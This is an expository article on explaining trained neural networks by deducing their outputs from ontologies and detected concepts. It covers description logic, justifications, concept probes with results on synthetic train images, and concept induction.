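# Explaining learned models by deduction from background knowledge

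## Background on learners, ontologies and deduction

Deductive reconstruction explains the output of a trained machine-learning model. A symbolic reasoner, which is a separate program, tries to derive the same output from general statements about the domain and observed facts about the case. Suppose a neural network labels a photograph "kitchen". If the reasoner's knowledge includes the statement that a room with a cooking appliance and a sink is a kitchen, and someone has recorded a stove and a sink in the photograph, then the reasoner can derive the label, and the steps of the derivation serve as the explanation. The method, also called rational reconstruction, combines two branches of artificial intelligence: machine learning, which fits models to data, and knowledge representation, which expresses knowledge in formal languages from which programs can draw conclusions.

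### Why a learner's output comes without a reason

A learner is the trained model whose outputs call for explanation. It may be a neural network, or a few hundred decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote. Training adjusts the learner's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. A trained network for photographs takes the pixel values, multiplies and adds them through many layers of weights, and produces one score per label. Anyone with access to the network can check each multiplication, but no step is an inference from an object in the photograph, such as a stove, to a label. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, attribute this to the way a network spreads its information over all its weighted connections. Van Harmelen and ten Teije (2019), in *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning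 and Reasoning Systems*, list opacity among the persistent limits of learners, along with their need for large amounts of data and their failure to use prior knowledge.

The score gives some idea of the learner's confidence, but a single number lacks context, as Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*. They contrast learners with the expert systems of earlier decades. Unlike a learner, MYCIN, a program for medical diagnosis, could list the rules it had applied to reach a conclusion. People had written those rules, so the list was already an explanation of sorts.

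Some learners output symbols along with a label, such as the names of objects in an image. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, call these systems comprehensible, in contrast to opaque systems, which show nothing about how they get from input to output. They consider comprehensible systems insufficient because users must work out how the symbols relate to the decision, and users with different knowledge may reach different explanations. They propose using a reasoning engine to deduce the connection by combining the symbols with a knowledge base about the domain.

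### Axioms, facts and class expressions

The knowledge base in such a scheme is often an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations with axioms that state how they connect. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) uses a university as an example. Its ontology has general axioms, called the TBox, which hold for every member of a class: all researchers are people who hold a PhD, and all professors are researchers with tenure. It also has facts about individuals, called the ABox: Bob is a researcher, Mike is a professor, and Mike supervises Bob. Because the classes form a hierarchy, with Professor under Researcher and Researcher under Person, many facts can be deduced instead of recorded. For example, Mike is a professor, so he is also a researcher and has a PhD.

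Most ontologies, including those written in the web standard OWL, use a description logic, one of a family of languages designed so that programs can reason over them in practice. The kitchen example looks like this in a description logic, where *p* is the photograph and *a*, *b* and *c* are three objects in it.

| In words | In description logic |
|---|---|
| Every stove is a cooking appliance | Stove ⊑ CookingAppliance |
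| Every oven is a cooking appliance | Oven ⊑ CookingAppliance |
| Whatever contains a cooking appliance and a sink is a kitchen | ∃contains.CookingAppliance ⊓ ∃contains.Sink ⊑ Kitchen |
| *p* contains *a*, a stove | contains(*p*, *a*), Stove(*a*) |
| *p* contains *b*, a sink | contains(*p*, *b*), Sink(*b*) |
| *p* contains *c*, an oven | contains(*p*, *c*), Oven(*c*) |

The left side of the kitchen axiom is a class expression, a class built from simpler ones. The sign ⊓ means "and", and ∃contains.Sink is the class of things that contain at least one sink. Richer description logics add "or", "not" and a universal form. For example, ∀contains.¬Bed is the class of things whose contents are all non-beds, including an empty room. Reasoning takes more computation in richer logics. The logic called EL, which has only "and" and the ∃ form, allows reasoning in polynomial time and is enough for the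 whole table.

Background knowledge can also take the form of if-then rules, which overlap with ontologies. Sarker and colleagues give the standard translation of ontology axioms into first-order logic, under which the stove axiom becomes "for every *x*, if *x* is a stove, then *x* is a cooking appliance".

An interpretation assigns a set of objects to every class, a set of pairs to every relation and an object to every name. It satisfies Stove ⊑ CookingAppliance if the set for Stove lies inside the set for CookingAppliance. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) states that an interpretation is a model of the ontology only if it satisfies all the general axioms and all the facts. This meaning of "model" differs from the one used in machine learning. The ontology entails a statement, meaning that the statement follows from it, if the statement is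 true in every one of its models. The table does not mention beds, so it entails neither that *p* contains a bed nor that *p* contains none. An explanation that relies on the absence of something therefore needs a premise stating that it is absent.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Van Harmelen and ten Teije trace the usual contrast between reasoning and learning to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in the late nineteenth century. Deduction derives a specific conclusion φ from a general theory *T*, written *T* ⊢ φ. Induction starts from specific observations φ₁ to φₙ and looks for a theory *T* from which each follows.

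The label "kitchen" for photograph *p* follows deductively from the premises in the table. Object *a* is a stove, and therefore a cooking appliance. Since *p* contains *a* and the sink *b*, it contains a cooking appliance and a sink. It therefore falls under the class expression on the left of the kitchen axiom, so it is a kitchen.

An induction problem replaces the kitchen axiom with forty photographs, each with a list of its contents and half of them labelled "kitchen". The task is to find the axiom. "Contains a cooking appliance and a sink" may fit all forty. "Contains a sink" may fit them too, if the other twenty photographs show streets and bedrooms but no bathroom. The examples are not enough to determine which is right, and another photograph could refute either.

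Abduction works backwards from a conclusion to a missing premise. If the kitchen axiom is back in place but whoever recorded the contents of *p* overlooked the sink, the label no longer follows. Adding "*p* contains a sink" would restore the conclusion, so it is a candidate hypothesis. So would adding "*p* is a kitchen", but that would explain nothing, so every practical form of abduction restricts the hypotheses it accepts.

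Lambrix (2019), in *Completing and Debugging Ontologies*, gives an exact definition of repair for faulty ontologies. The input is an ontology, a set of axioms that should follow from it and a set that should not. A repair consists of a set of axioms to add and a set to delete, such that the repaired ontology is consistent and entails everything in the first input set and nothing in the second. An oracle, representing a human expert, must also judge each addition true and each deletion false. Many repairs usually pass these tests, so Lambrix ranks them by how much correct and how little incorrect information can be derived from the repaired ontology, and by whether they contain anything superfluous. These criteria can conflict, since a repair with nothing superfluous may omit true statements that a longer one would supply. Lambrix's definition covers only general axioms, but the overlooked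 sink is a problem of the same form in which the missing item is a fact.

### Justifications

The table holds three axioms and six facts, and the deduction above did not use all of them. A justification for a conclusion is a set of axioms and facts that entails it and has no smaller subset that does. Lambrix states this definition for axioms; here it also covers facts. The label "kitchen" has a justification of six statements: the stove axiom, the kitchen axiom, the two facts about the stove and the two about the sink.

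The conclusion has a second justification, in which the oven axiom and the two oven facts replace their stove counterparts. A conclusion can have many justifications, all equally valid, and the logic does not determine which one a reader should see. Unlike a proof, a justification lists only the premises and leaves the inference steps to the reader or another program.

Programs can find justifications without access to the workings of the reasoner. In one procedure that Lambrix describes, the program adds statements to an empty set until the conclusion follows, then removes every statement the conclusion doesn't need. It finds the remaining justifications with a search based on hitting sets. A hitting set contains at least one statement from every justification, so deleting it removes the conclusion. For the photograph, the kitchen axiom alone is a hitting set, and so is either fact about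 the sink. The stove axiom is not, because deleting it leaves the argument from the oven intact. A sceptical reader can therefore use hitting sets to decide which premises to check first.

### The design of 2019 and its revision

Van Harmelen and ten Teije published their account as part of a catalogue of designs for systems that combine learning and reasoning, which they checked against more than fifty papers. In the basic design for explanation, data go into a learner, the learner's symbolic output goes into a reasoner, and the reasoner produces an explanation, also in symbols. A second design differs only in giving the reasoner background knowledge as a further input. They describe this design as "deductively reconstructing an explanation for the results of the learner". The background knowledge never reaches the learner, so the design can work with a model that somebody else trained and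 will not alter.

The diagram does not show where the reasoner gets facts about the image. If the learner outputs only the word "kitchen", the reasoner has a conclusion and some general axioms, but not the fact that the image contains a stove. *Modular design patterns for hybrid learning and reasoning systems* (van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues, 2021), which revises the catalogue, partly addresses this by giving the reasoner the input together with the label. But an image is a grid of pixels, which a description logic cannot use directly. Something has to turn the photograph into facts such as "*p* contains a stove". That may be a human annotator, a public database, an object detector, or a program that reads the learner's internal activations, and any mistakes it makes carry over into the explanation.

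The 2019 design draws on two systems. Sarker and colleagues looked for class expressions that fit the images in one category and exclude the others. Tiddi, d'Aquin and Motta (2015), in *Data Patterns Explained with Linked Data*, built Dedalo, a program that gathers statements from linked public datasets to explain why certain items form a group, such as the weeks in which web searches for a fantasy series peak. "Deductively" describes these systems only loosely, because both start from positive and negative examples and search for a general description that separates the two, which van Harmelen and ten Teije themselves define as induction. Both systems use deduction to test whether a candidate description covers a given example.

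Van Bekkum and colleagues also distinguish explanations of one output from explanations of a whole model. In the first case, the reasoner receives an output of the trained learner and justifies it, for example by saying that a photograph is a kitchen because it shows a stove and a sink. In the second, the explaining program receives the trained learner itself and gives a general account of it, for example that it outputs "kitchen" for whatever contains a cooking appliance and a sink. Their example of the second kind is a system in which another neural network turns a classifier's input-output behaviour into first-order formulas. Unlike an account of one output, an account of the whole model makes a claim about every future input, so a single counterexample can refute it. Van Bekkum and colleagues place Dedalo and the work of Sarker and colleagues in the first category, although these systems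 describe a group of outputs, which falls between the two. They also warn that the justification need not reflect the learner's own computation.

### Knowledge in training, and a reasoner that inspects training

Background knowledge can also enter earlier, while the learner is being trained. Van Bekkum and colleagues treat this as a separate design and cite a survey of over a hundred systems that follow it. One common technique is a semantic loss function. Training normally minimises a measure of error on the examples, and a semantic loss adds a penalty for outputs that violate the background knowledge, such as the label "kitchen" on a photograph without a cooking appliance. This produces a different learner, perhaps a better one, but its outputs are still scores computed by layers of weights, so they still need to be explained. The review *Combining Machine Learning and Ontology* (2024)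 also puts the use of ontologies in training and in explanation under separate headings.

In another design, the reasoner examines how learning went rather than individual outputs. The 2019 catalogue's example is *Knowledge-based Transfer Learning Explanation* (Chen, Lécué and colleagues, 2018). Transfer learning reuses what a model learned on one task as a starting point for another. Chen and colleagues wanted to explain to people without training in machine learning why this sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

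They predicted whether flights in the United States would leave late. They set up 92 learning domains, each with its own airline, origin and destination, and tested transfer between every ordered pair, 8,372 in all. For each pair, they trained a convolutional network on the first domain and carried its feature-extracting layers over to the second, once with those layers frozen and once with them free to adjust. They compared both results with a network trained on the second domain alone. The loss in performance with frozen layers measures how specific the learned features are to the first domain, and the gain with adjustable layers measures how general they are. To score transferability, they subtracted the loss from the gain and halved the result.

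The ontology supplies the vocabulary for the explanation. A reasoner combines each domain's axioms and flight records with facts from DBpedia, a public database drawn from Wikipedia, and computes everything they entail. A consistency check guards against false matches. For example, the airport code LAX also matched a song called "L.A. International Airport", and the check found the error because an axiom states that nothing is both a location and a song. The program then computes the correlation between transferability and each candidate piece of evidence, which may be a single entailment that both domains share, a combination of several, or an overall rate of change between the domains.

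Transfer tended to be worse when a high proportion of entailments held in only one of the two domains (correlation below −0.2). The proportion of shared entailments barely mattered (correlation under 0.08). With the most sparing selection of outside knowledge, 11.3 percent of individual entailments correlated positively with transferability and 19.1 percent negatively. Flying with a big airline in both domains was associated with good transfer, and departing from San Francisco with bad transfer.

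These findings are easy to read, but the threshold for accepting them was low. Chen and colleagues accepted any statistically significant correlation of at least 0.1 in either direction, and a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only one percent of the variance. They used deduction to produce the candidates and statistics to choose among them. The success or failure of a transfer therefore does not follow from the evidence as "kitchen" follows from its justification. *Augmenting Transfer Learning with Semantic Reasoning* (2019) instead uses ontologies before the transfer, to decide when to transfer and what.

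### Two jobs for deduction

A reasoner can derive a single output in two ways, depending on whether its premises include the learner. In the first, it shows that background knowledge *K* and facts *F* about the case together entail the output, as in the kitchen argument. In the second, it adds *N*, a logical encoding of the learner, and shows that *N*, *K* and *F* together entail the output.

Van Bekkum and colleagues observe that a trained network performs a deduction whenever it runs, with the weights and the input as premises and the output as the conclusion. Encoding a learner in logic is therefore a reasonable idea, but people cannot interpret the network's premises.

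Deduction from domain knowledge alone and deduction that also uses an encoding of the learner can give different results when the learner is wrong. For example, a learner that outputs "kitchen" for any room with white tiles and a steel worktop will mislabel a photograph of a mortuary that has both. The reasoner can't derive the label from domain knowledge alone, because the mortuary has no stove. This failure may alert a user to an error or to a gap in the ontology. If the premises include the encoding, the label follows from the tiles and the worktop. For a real kitchen with white tiles, a steel worktop, a stove and a sink, both derivations succeed, but the first cites the stove and the sink, while the second cites the tiles and the worktop. If a different learner also outputs "kitchen", the derivation from domain knowledge still holds, but the one that uses the encoding has to be redone.

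Domain knowledge is still useful in the second job. Sarker and colleagues illustrate this with two rules that someone might extract from a network. In their suggested reading, an oak together with some condition *q* gives the output *r*, and so does a maple together with *q*. Given the axioms that oaks and maples are trees, the rule that a tree together with *q* gives *r* can replace both. The new rule is shorter and more general. With the axioms, it entails both of the old rules, but they entail it only if every tree in the domain is an oak or a maple. For a birch that satisfies *q*, only the new rule predicts *r*.

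A decision tree is easy to encode in logic, since each path from root to leaf is already an if-then rule. Encoding a neural network requires stating the arithmetic of every layer, and van Harmelen and ten Teije note that logical reasoners tend to run into combinatorial explosions as the number of axioms grows.

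## Deriving one output from detected concepts and an ontology

The derivation of "kitchen" relied on someone recording the stove and the sink. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, obtain such facts from the learner itself. They train small classifiers to detect an ontology's concepts from a neural network's activations, the numbers its neurons output while it processes an image. A reasoner then derives the network's output from the detected concepts and the ontology's axioms. The method does not require retraining or altering the network. The premises include no encoding of the network, so the derivation still rests on domain knowledge.

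### The ontology and the output class

The user starts with a trained network and an ontology that contains a class matching the network's output. A public ontology may work if it covers the domain. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite wrote their own for a set of artificial train images. The trains differ in the number, size and shape of their wagons, and a wagon may hold circles, other geometric figures or nothing. In the ontology, a wagon with at least one circle is a passenger car, and a wagon whose figures are not circles is a freight wagon. Five more axioms lead from wagons to the class TypeB.

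| In words | In description logic |
|---|---|
| A train with at least two freight wagons is a freight train | (≥ 2 has.FreightWagon) ⊑ FreightTrain |
| A train with at least two long wagons, or at least three wagons, is a long train | (≥ 2 has.LongWagon) ⊔ (≥ 3 has.Wagon) ⊑ LongTrain |
| A train with a long passenger car, or at least two passenger cars, is a passenger train | ∃has.(PassengerCar ⊓ LongWagon) ⊔ (≥ 2 has.PassengerCar) ⊑ PassengerTrain |
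| The long freight trains are exactly the freight trains that are also long trains | LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain |
| The type B trains are exactly the passenger trains and the long freight trains | TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain |

The sign ⊔ means "or", and ≡ means that two classes have the same members, so a reasoner can use the last two axioms in either direction. The ontology defines two more types in the same way. Type A consists of war trains and empty trains. A train is a war train if it has a passenger car and a reinforced car, which has two walls on each side. The wagons of an empty train hold no figures. Type C consists of rural trains and mixed trains.

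An explanation can be only as detailed as the ontology. If the ontology described lines and circles instead of freight, the explanations would too. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compare this to explaining a geometric fact in Cartesian or polar coordinates, where the two explanations differ but both make sense.

They trained three convolutional networks, one per type, each on 25,000 images. Each network classified about 99 percent of 10,000 test images correctly. The training used only the type labels, so any trace of freight wagons in the activations must come from learning to tell the types apart.

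### Choosing relevant concepts

Each concept needs its own detector and its own labelled images, so the user has to choose a few. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite look for concepts that are relevant to the output class, and they define relevance through the ontology. Let *T* be the general axioms and *x* a new individual. A concept C₁ is relevant to a concept C₂ if there is a set *A* of simple facts and negated facts for which all of the following hold, where ⊨ means "entails" and ⊥ is a contradiction:

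- (*T*, *A*) ⊭ C₂(*x*)
- (*T*, *A* ∪ {C₁(*x*)}) ⊨ C₂(*x*)
- (*T*, *A* ∪ {C₁(*x*)}) ⊭ ⊥

C₁ is relevant to C₂ if there is some set of facts *A* from which C₂ does not follow, and adding C₁ makes it follow without causing a contradiction. To show that LongTrain is relevant to TypeB, let *A* contain only FreightTrain(*x*). A freight train need not be of type B, because it may be short and have no passenger cars. Adding LongTrain(*x*) makes *x* a long freight train and therefore of type B.

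The condition about contradictions is necessary because a contradiction entails every statement. Without the condition, having an open-roofed wagon would count as relevant to type B, because *A* could contain the negation of that fact. Adding the fact itself would then create a contradiction, which entails TypeB(*x*).

A concept is relevant to a learner if it is relevant to the class that matches the learner's output. This definition refers only to the ontology, so experiments have to test its predictions about the network. For example, the activations of a network trained to recognise type B trains should carry information about whether a train is long, unless the network separates the types in a way the ontology doesn't describe.

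### Training the mapping networks

A mapping network is a small classifier, known in the wider literature as a probe, that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for one concept. Its input is the activations of the main network (the model being explained), not the image itself. To train a mapping network for LongTrain, the user runs labelled images through the main network, records the activations, and fits the mapping network to predict each image's label from its activations.

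De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried two designs for the mapping networks. The first is a single neuron that computes a weighted sum of the activations. It can detect a concept only if a flat boundary separates the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it. The second has three layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons, so its boundary can be curved. In most experiments, the input was the roughly 10,500 activations that enter and leave the fully connected layers at the end of the main network. They trained each mapping network on 800 images, validated it on 200 and tested it on 1,000.

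### From detected concepts to a conclusion

For a new image, the outputs of the mapping networks become facts. In de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's worked example, the type B network correctly classifies an image *i*₁. From this output and the ontology alone, a user can conclude only that *i*₁ is a passenger train or a long freight train. The mapping networks then detect a long train and a freight train but no passenger train, so the reasoner receives three facts: LongTrain(*i*₁), FreightTrain(*i*₁) and ¬PassengerTrain(*i*₁).

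The conclusion to derive is TypeB(*i*₁). Since *i*₁ is both a long train and a freight train, it is a long freight train. Every long freight train is of type B, so *i*₁ is of type B. The justification has four members:

- LongTrain(*i*₁)
- FreightTrain(*i*₁)
- LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain
- TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain

If any of the four is missing, the conclusion no longer follows. The fact ¬PassengerTrain(*i*₁) is not one of the four, because the conclusion follows without it.

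The justification also omits the axioms about wagons, because FreightTrain(*i*₁) came directly from a mapping network and not from a count of freight wagons. A user therefore can't learn from it why this is a freight train. Explaining that would require mapping networks for more basic concepts, and each additional detection could introduce an error.

### Finding every justification

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite computed the justifications with an algorithm from Horridge's 2011 doctoral thesis. Programs that compute justifications commonly follow the procedure Lambrix describes. They grow and shrink a set of statements to find one justification, then search for the others with a hitting-set tree.

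Suppose the program adds the TypeB axiom, ¬PassengerTrain(*i*₁), the LongFreightTrain axiom, LongTrain(*i*₁) and FreightTrain(*i*₁), in that order. The conclusion follows after the fifth addition. The program then tries removing each statement in turn, and finds that only ¬PassengerTrain(*i*₁) can be removed without losing the conclusion. One pass is enough, because a statement that is necessary in a larger set is still necessary after other statements are removed.

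Image *i*₁ has just one justification. If a faulty mapping network had reported a passenger train, there would be another, consisting of PassengerTrain(*i*₁) and the TypeB axiom. The hitting-set tree would find it in these steps:

1. The root of the tree holds the justification with four members, and one branch leads from it for each member.
2. On each branch, the program deletes that member from the complete collection of axioms and facts and searches what remains for a justification.
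3. After the deletion of the TypeB axiom, the conclusion no longer follows, so the branch ends. After the deletion of LongTrain(*i*₁), the program finds the justification that uses PassengerTrain(*i*₁).
4. The new justification gets branches of its own. Deleting either PassengerTrain(*i*₁) or the TypeB axiom as well removes the conclusion, so both branches end.

The deletions along a finished branch form a hitting set. When all branches have ended, the program has found every justification. Suppose it had missed one. No justification contains another, so each justification in the tree has some member that the missing one lacks. Following the branch for such a member at every step would delete nothing from the missing justification, so the conclusion would still follow and the branch could not have ended.

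However, the list of justifications may be too long to compute. A second sink in the kitchen photograph would raise the number from two to four, since the stove or the oven can go with either sink. If a definition had *n* requirements and the image met each in two ways, there would be 2ⁿ justifications. Twenty requirements would give more than a million, although the number of facts grows only in proportion to *n*. The train experiments avoid this problem by using a few facts about the whole train instead of separate facts about every wagon.

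### When the derivation fails

Suppose the mapping network for FreightTrain gives the wrong answer for *i*₁, so that the facts are LongTrain(*i*₁), ¬FreightTrain(*i*₁) and ¬PassengerTrain(*i*₁). Under the TypeB axiom, only long freight trains and passenger trains can be type B, and these facts say that *i*₁ is neither. The reasoner can therefore derive ¬TypeB(*i*₁) instead of TypeB(*i*₁), the network's output.

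A more cautious user might record only the concepts that the mapping networks detect and treat the rest as unknown. The evidence would then be insufficient to derive either TypeB(*i*₁) or its negation. Recording negative results gives the reasoner more premises, but each missed detection makes one of them false.

A derivation can fail because a mapping network missed a concept, the main network misclassified the image, the ontology lacks an axiom, or the user chose too few concepts. When the reasoner derives the opposite of the output, the user can narrow down the cause by asking for a justification of that result. The justification for ¬TypeB(*i*₁) consists of ¬FreightTrain(*i*₁), ¬PassengerTrain(*i*₁) and the two equivalence axioms. If the network's output is right, at least one of these four statements is wrong. A user who sees two wagons carrying freight in *i*₁ can tell that ¬FreightTrain(*i*₁)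 is wrong. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite mention abduction and belief revision as ways to repair missing or conflicting facts, but do not study either.

### Results on the trains

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained mapping networks for 11 concepts on each of the three main networks and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. Accuracy was usually highest for relevant concepts and lowest for irrelevant ones. For example, the mapping network for reinforced cars worked better on the type A network, to which the concept is relevant, than on the other two. Open-roofed cars are irrelevant to all three types, and no mapping network could detect them reliably.

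Relevant concepts were not always easier to detect than irrelevant ones. Having a long wagon is relevant to type B but was harder to detect in the type B network than other relevant concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to redundancy, since a network that already distinguishes long trains and passenger trains gains little from also detecting long wagons. LongTrain is irrelevant to type C but could be detected from the type C network's activations, because most type C trains in the images were long. Successful detection may therefore reflect a bias in the training images rather than the definition of the class.

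Detecting concepts from activations also required fewer labelled images than detecting them directly from the images. For the four relevant concepts with the highest accuracy in each main network, the researchers trained convolutional networks to detect them directly from the images, choosing among 22 designs. With up to 1,000 labelled images, the mapping networks were usually more accurate than these convolutional networks, especially when there were few labels.

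A mapping network could still be relying on an accidental pattern among thousands of activations. To check for this, the researchers slid a grey square across each image and recorded how the mapping network's output changed. For a freight train with two freight wagons, the output changed when the square covered either one, as it should if a freight train must have at least two. For a train with two long wagons, the output for "has a long wagon" dropped only when the square covered part of both, since one long wagon is enough. The researchers made 1,200 such maps, from 12 mapping networks and 100 images, and found the response understandable for 94 percent of the images. They judged this by eye and already knew which concept each map concerned, so the figure is probably too high.

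A procedure called Input Reduce then looked for the activations each mapping network needs. It works backwards from the last layer of the main network. At each layer, it combines that layer's neurons with the best set found so far, trains a mapping network on them, drops the 20 percent of inputs that matter least, and repeats. It stops when a layer brings no improvement. On average, the final sets contained about 5 percent of the original activations and gave similar accuracy.

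Results varied widely around the average. In the type A network, 4 activations out of 10,480 were enough to detect war trains, and accuracy rose from 97.2 to 99.3 percent. Detecting freight wagons in the type B network took 2,374 activations. War trains are one of the two kinds of type A train, so having a few neurons that detect them would help a network recognise type A.

The final test used 1,000 images per network, all showing the type that the network had learned to recognise. The researchers computed every justification from the detections of four mapping networks and counted a justification as correct if all the detections it used were right.

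| Main network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

At least one justification was correct for 99.8, 96.3 and 99.5 percent of the images respectively. However, a user who receives one correct and one incorrect justification cannot tell from the logic which is correct. With the type A network, about one in seven images had such a pair.

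Type B had the most missing justifications, possibly because deriving a long freight train requires two correct detections, while a single detection of a war train or a mixed train is enough for types A and C. The images were artificial and the ontology matched the labels exactly, and De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expect more errors in less favourable conditions. They also say that a justification does not necessarily describe how the network reached its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reinforces this doubt by noting that probes detect correlations instead of causal variables.

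### Tracing an error into the main network

When a mapping network misses a concept, the error may lie in either the mapping network or the main network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2025) test the main network in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*. For each concept, they select the neurons whose activations best separate images with the concept from images without it. They needed between 10 and 40 neurons per concept in the type A network, which has roughly two million. They then set each selected neuron to its median value for images that contain the concept and observe how the output changes.

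They applied this to images of type A trains that the main network had failed to recognise. In some of these images, the mapping network missed a reinforced car. Setting the neurons for reinforced cars to "present" corrected the output in 96.1 percent of such cases, and doing the same for missed passenger cars corrected it in 98.7 percent. The missed detections had therefore correctly indicated what went wrong in the main network.

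The same technique showed that the network had learned one axiom in only one direction. The axiom says that an empty train has no passenger cars, which is equivalent to saying that a train with a passenger car is not empty. The researchers took 1,000 images of trains with passenger cars and set the neurons for EmptyTrain to "present". In 95.6 percent of the images, the output of the mapping network for passenger cars switched to "absent". When they set the neurons for passenger cars to "present" in 1,000 images of empty trains, EmptyTrain switched to "absent" in only 2 percent. A reasoner treats the two statements as interchangeable, so it can draw an inference that the network does not make.

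The technique worked about as well on photographs of German traffic signs. The researchers trained a network to tell four kinds of sign apart, then set its neurons for a black symbol or a black band to "present" or "absent". The output responded as the signs' definitions require in 91.4 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the test.

The results were weaker on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection. The researchers took a public network that sorts images into ImageNet's classes and collected 98 pictures of the face of the Rhodesian ridgeback, a dog breed. Setting the network's neurons for the face to "present" corrected its output for 48 percent of the 329 images in which it had missed the breed. The face is only one of the breed's identifying features, and the researchers had no ontology in which to look up others.

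### Labels and photographs

Most of the effort in building mapping networks goes into labelling images. De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, measured how many labelled images a probe needs. They tested five kinds of probe, including mapping networks, on eight main networks trained on trains, traffic signs, birds, clothes, scenes and ImageNet photographs. For relevant concepts, accuracy began to level off at around 200 labelled images. With 250, probes reached on average 97.3 percent of their highest measured accuracy. Because this percentage is relative to each probe's own best result, a probe can reach it and still detect a concept poorly if the concept leaves little trace in the activations. With the most data available, mapping networks were significantly more accurate than the other probes on seven of the eight main networks.

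On the trains and traffic signs, probes did as well with images taken entirely from the main network's own training set as with new ones. Label quality mattered more. Randomly flipping 20 percent of the labels reduced accuracy by 9.3 percent in relative terms. In the bird collection, 18.2 percent of the original labels for the chosen concepts were wrong, and training on the original labels reduced accuracy by 13.1 percent. Nearly all of these errors marked an absent concept as present, and such one-sided errors can mislead a probe more than random noise does.

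Official definitions are one possible source of an ontology for real images. The researchers based their traffic sign ontology on the 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals, which describes a stop sign, for example, as an octagon with a red background and the word "stop" in white. Few domains have official definitions this precise. The study measured how well probes detect the concepts but did not derive the signs from them. Another practical difficulty is choosing which layer of the main network to probe for a given concept. *Concept Probing* (2025), by de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, presents a method for doing this.

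In the master's thesis *Justifying the Output of Neural Networks by Guiding the Training with Ontologies* (NOVA University Lisbon), Patronilo (2025) tries to do without concept labels by training a new network in two parts, one that identifies concepts in the image and one that solves the task from those concepts. The detected concepts then serve as facts for a justification, as they do with mapping networks. However, this approach cannot explain an existing network and makes it harder to ensure that each concept has its intended meaning. For example, the label "type B" applies equally to a passenger train and a long freight train, so a network cannot learn from the label alone which is which.

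### When there is no ontology

Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, keep the mapping networks but learn the axioms. An induction program receives the detected concepts and the main network's outputs for many images and searches for definitions that connect them. Slides by Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, report how often the learned definitions agree with the main network (their fidelity). With the 11 concepts of the earlier study, fidelity was 99.7 percent for type A, 98.7 for type B and 99.3 for type C.

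The learned definition of type B was (FreightTrain ⊓ LongTrain) ⊔ (PassengerTrain ⊓ ¬EmptyTrain). It matches the original ontology except that it also requires a passenger train not to be empty. This requirement is redundant if all detections are right, but it may help when a mapping network wrongly detects a passenger train.

The choice of concepts also affects how easy the result is to read. When the program had only concepts about wagons, it defined type A as

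(∃has.PassengerCar ⊔ ¬∃has.FreightWagon) ⊓ (∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊔ ¬∃has.PassengerCar).

This definition requires a train with a passenger car to also have a reinforced car, and a train without a passenger car to have no freight wagon. This is equivalent to "war train or empty train", but few readers would see that immediately.

### The RevelioNN library

Agafonov and Ponomarev's *RevelioNN* describes a free software library that applies mapping networks to convolutional networks that have a yes-or-no output and run in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework. The library can search for the best layer by training one mapping network for every combination of layer and concept, or 200 networks for 20 layers and 10 concepts. A faster search skips some combinations but may miss the best layer.

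The library also offers a single, larger mapping network that detects all concepts at once. Because it has one output per concept, its training can include a semantic loss based on the ontology. This loss also applies to images without concept labels, so they can contribute to training.

RevelioNN passes the probability of each detection to a reasoner called BUNDLE and ranks the justifications by the resulting confidence, whereas the 2021 method turns every detection into a plain fact. In one example with artificial images of shapes, the mapping network detects a star and an ellipse. The ontology places images with both shapes in a class called EllStar, and every member of EllStar belongs to the output class C1. If the probabilities were 0.9 for the star and 0.8 for the ellipse, and the detections were independent, this justification would have a probability of 0.72. Such a ranking would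 help the user who has one correct and one incorrect justification for the same train. However, detectors that use the same activations may well make the same mistakes, and multiplying their probabilities would then give a misleading result.

Agafonov and Ponomarev also tried the library on photographs of pizzas. Their ontology defines a class of pizzas that have meat (bacon or pepperoni) or vegetables (both tomatoes and onions). For one pizza, the mapping network detected pepperoni, and covering parts of the photograph showed that the network had responded to the right area. The reasoner can derive meat from pepperoni, and the output class from meat. They give individual examples like this one but don't report how often the justifications are correct.

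## Finding a description that a group of outputs shares

The derivation for the type B train relied on an axiom that leads to the output class. If no ontology contains such an axiom, a program can try to learn one from the outputs. It compares the examples that the learner gave a particular label with the rest, and searches for a class expression that fits only the examples with that label. Ferreira and colleagues applied this search to concepts that mapping networks had detected. Most other systems use descriptions of the examples from human annotators or public databases, and don't examine the learner's internal state.

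### The task and the score

Sarker and Hitzler (2018), in *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics*, define the task, which they call concept induction. The input is a body of knowledge *K*, a set *P* of positive examples and a set *N* of negative examples. Here *K* includes both general axioms and facts about the examples. The goal is a class expression *C* that meets two conditions:

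- *K* ⊨ *C*(*p*) for every *p* in *P*
- *K* ⊭ *C*(*n*) for every *n* in *N*

The second condition requires only that *K* does not entail that a negative example lies inside *C*. *K* need not entail that the example lies outside *C*, so a gap in the records can make a poor expression look good. For example, if a photograph of a bathroom is a negative example and nobody recorded its sink, "contains a sink" counts as excluding the photograph.

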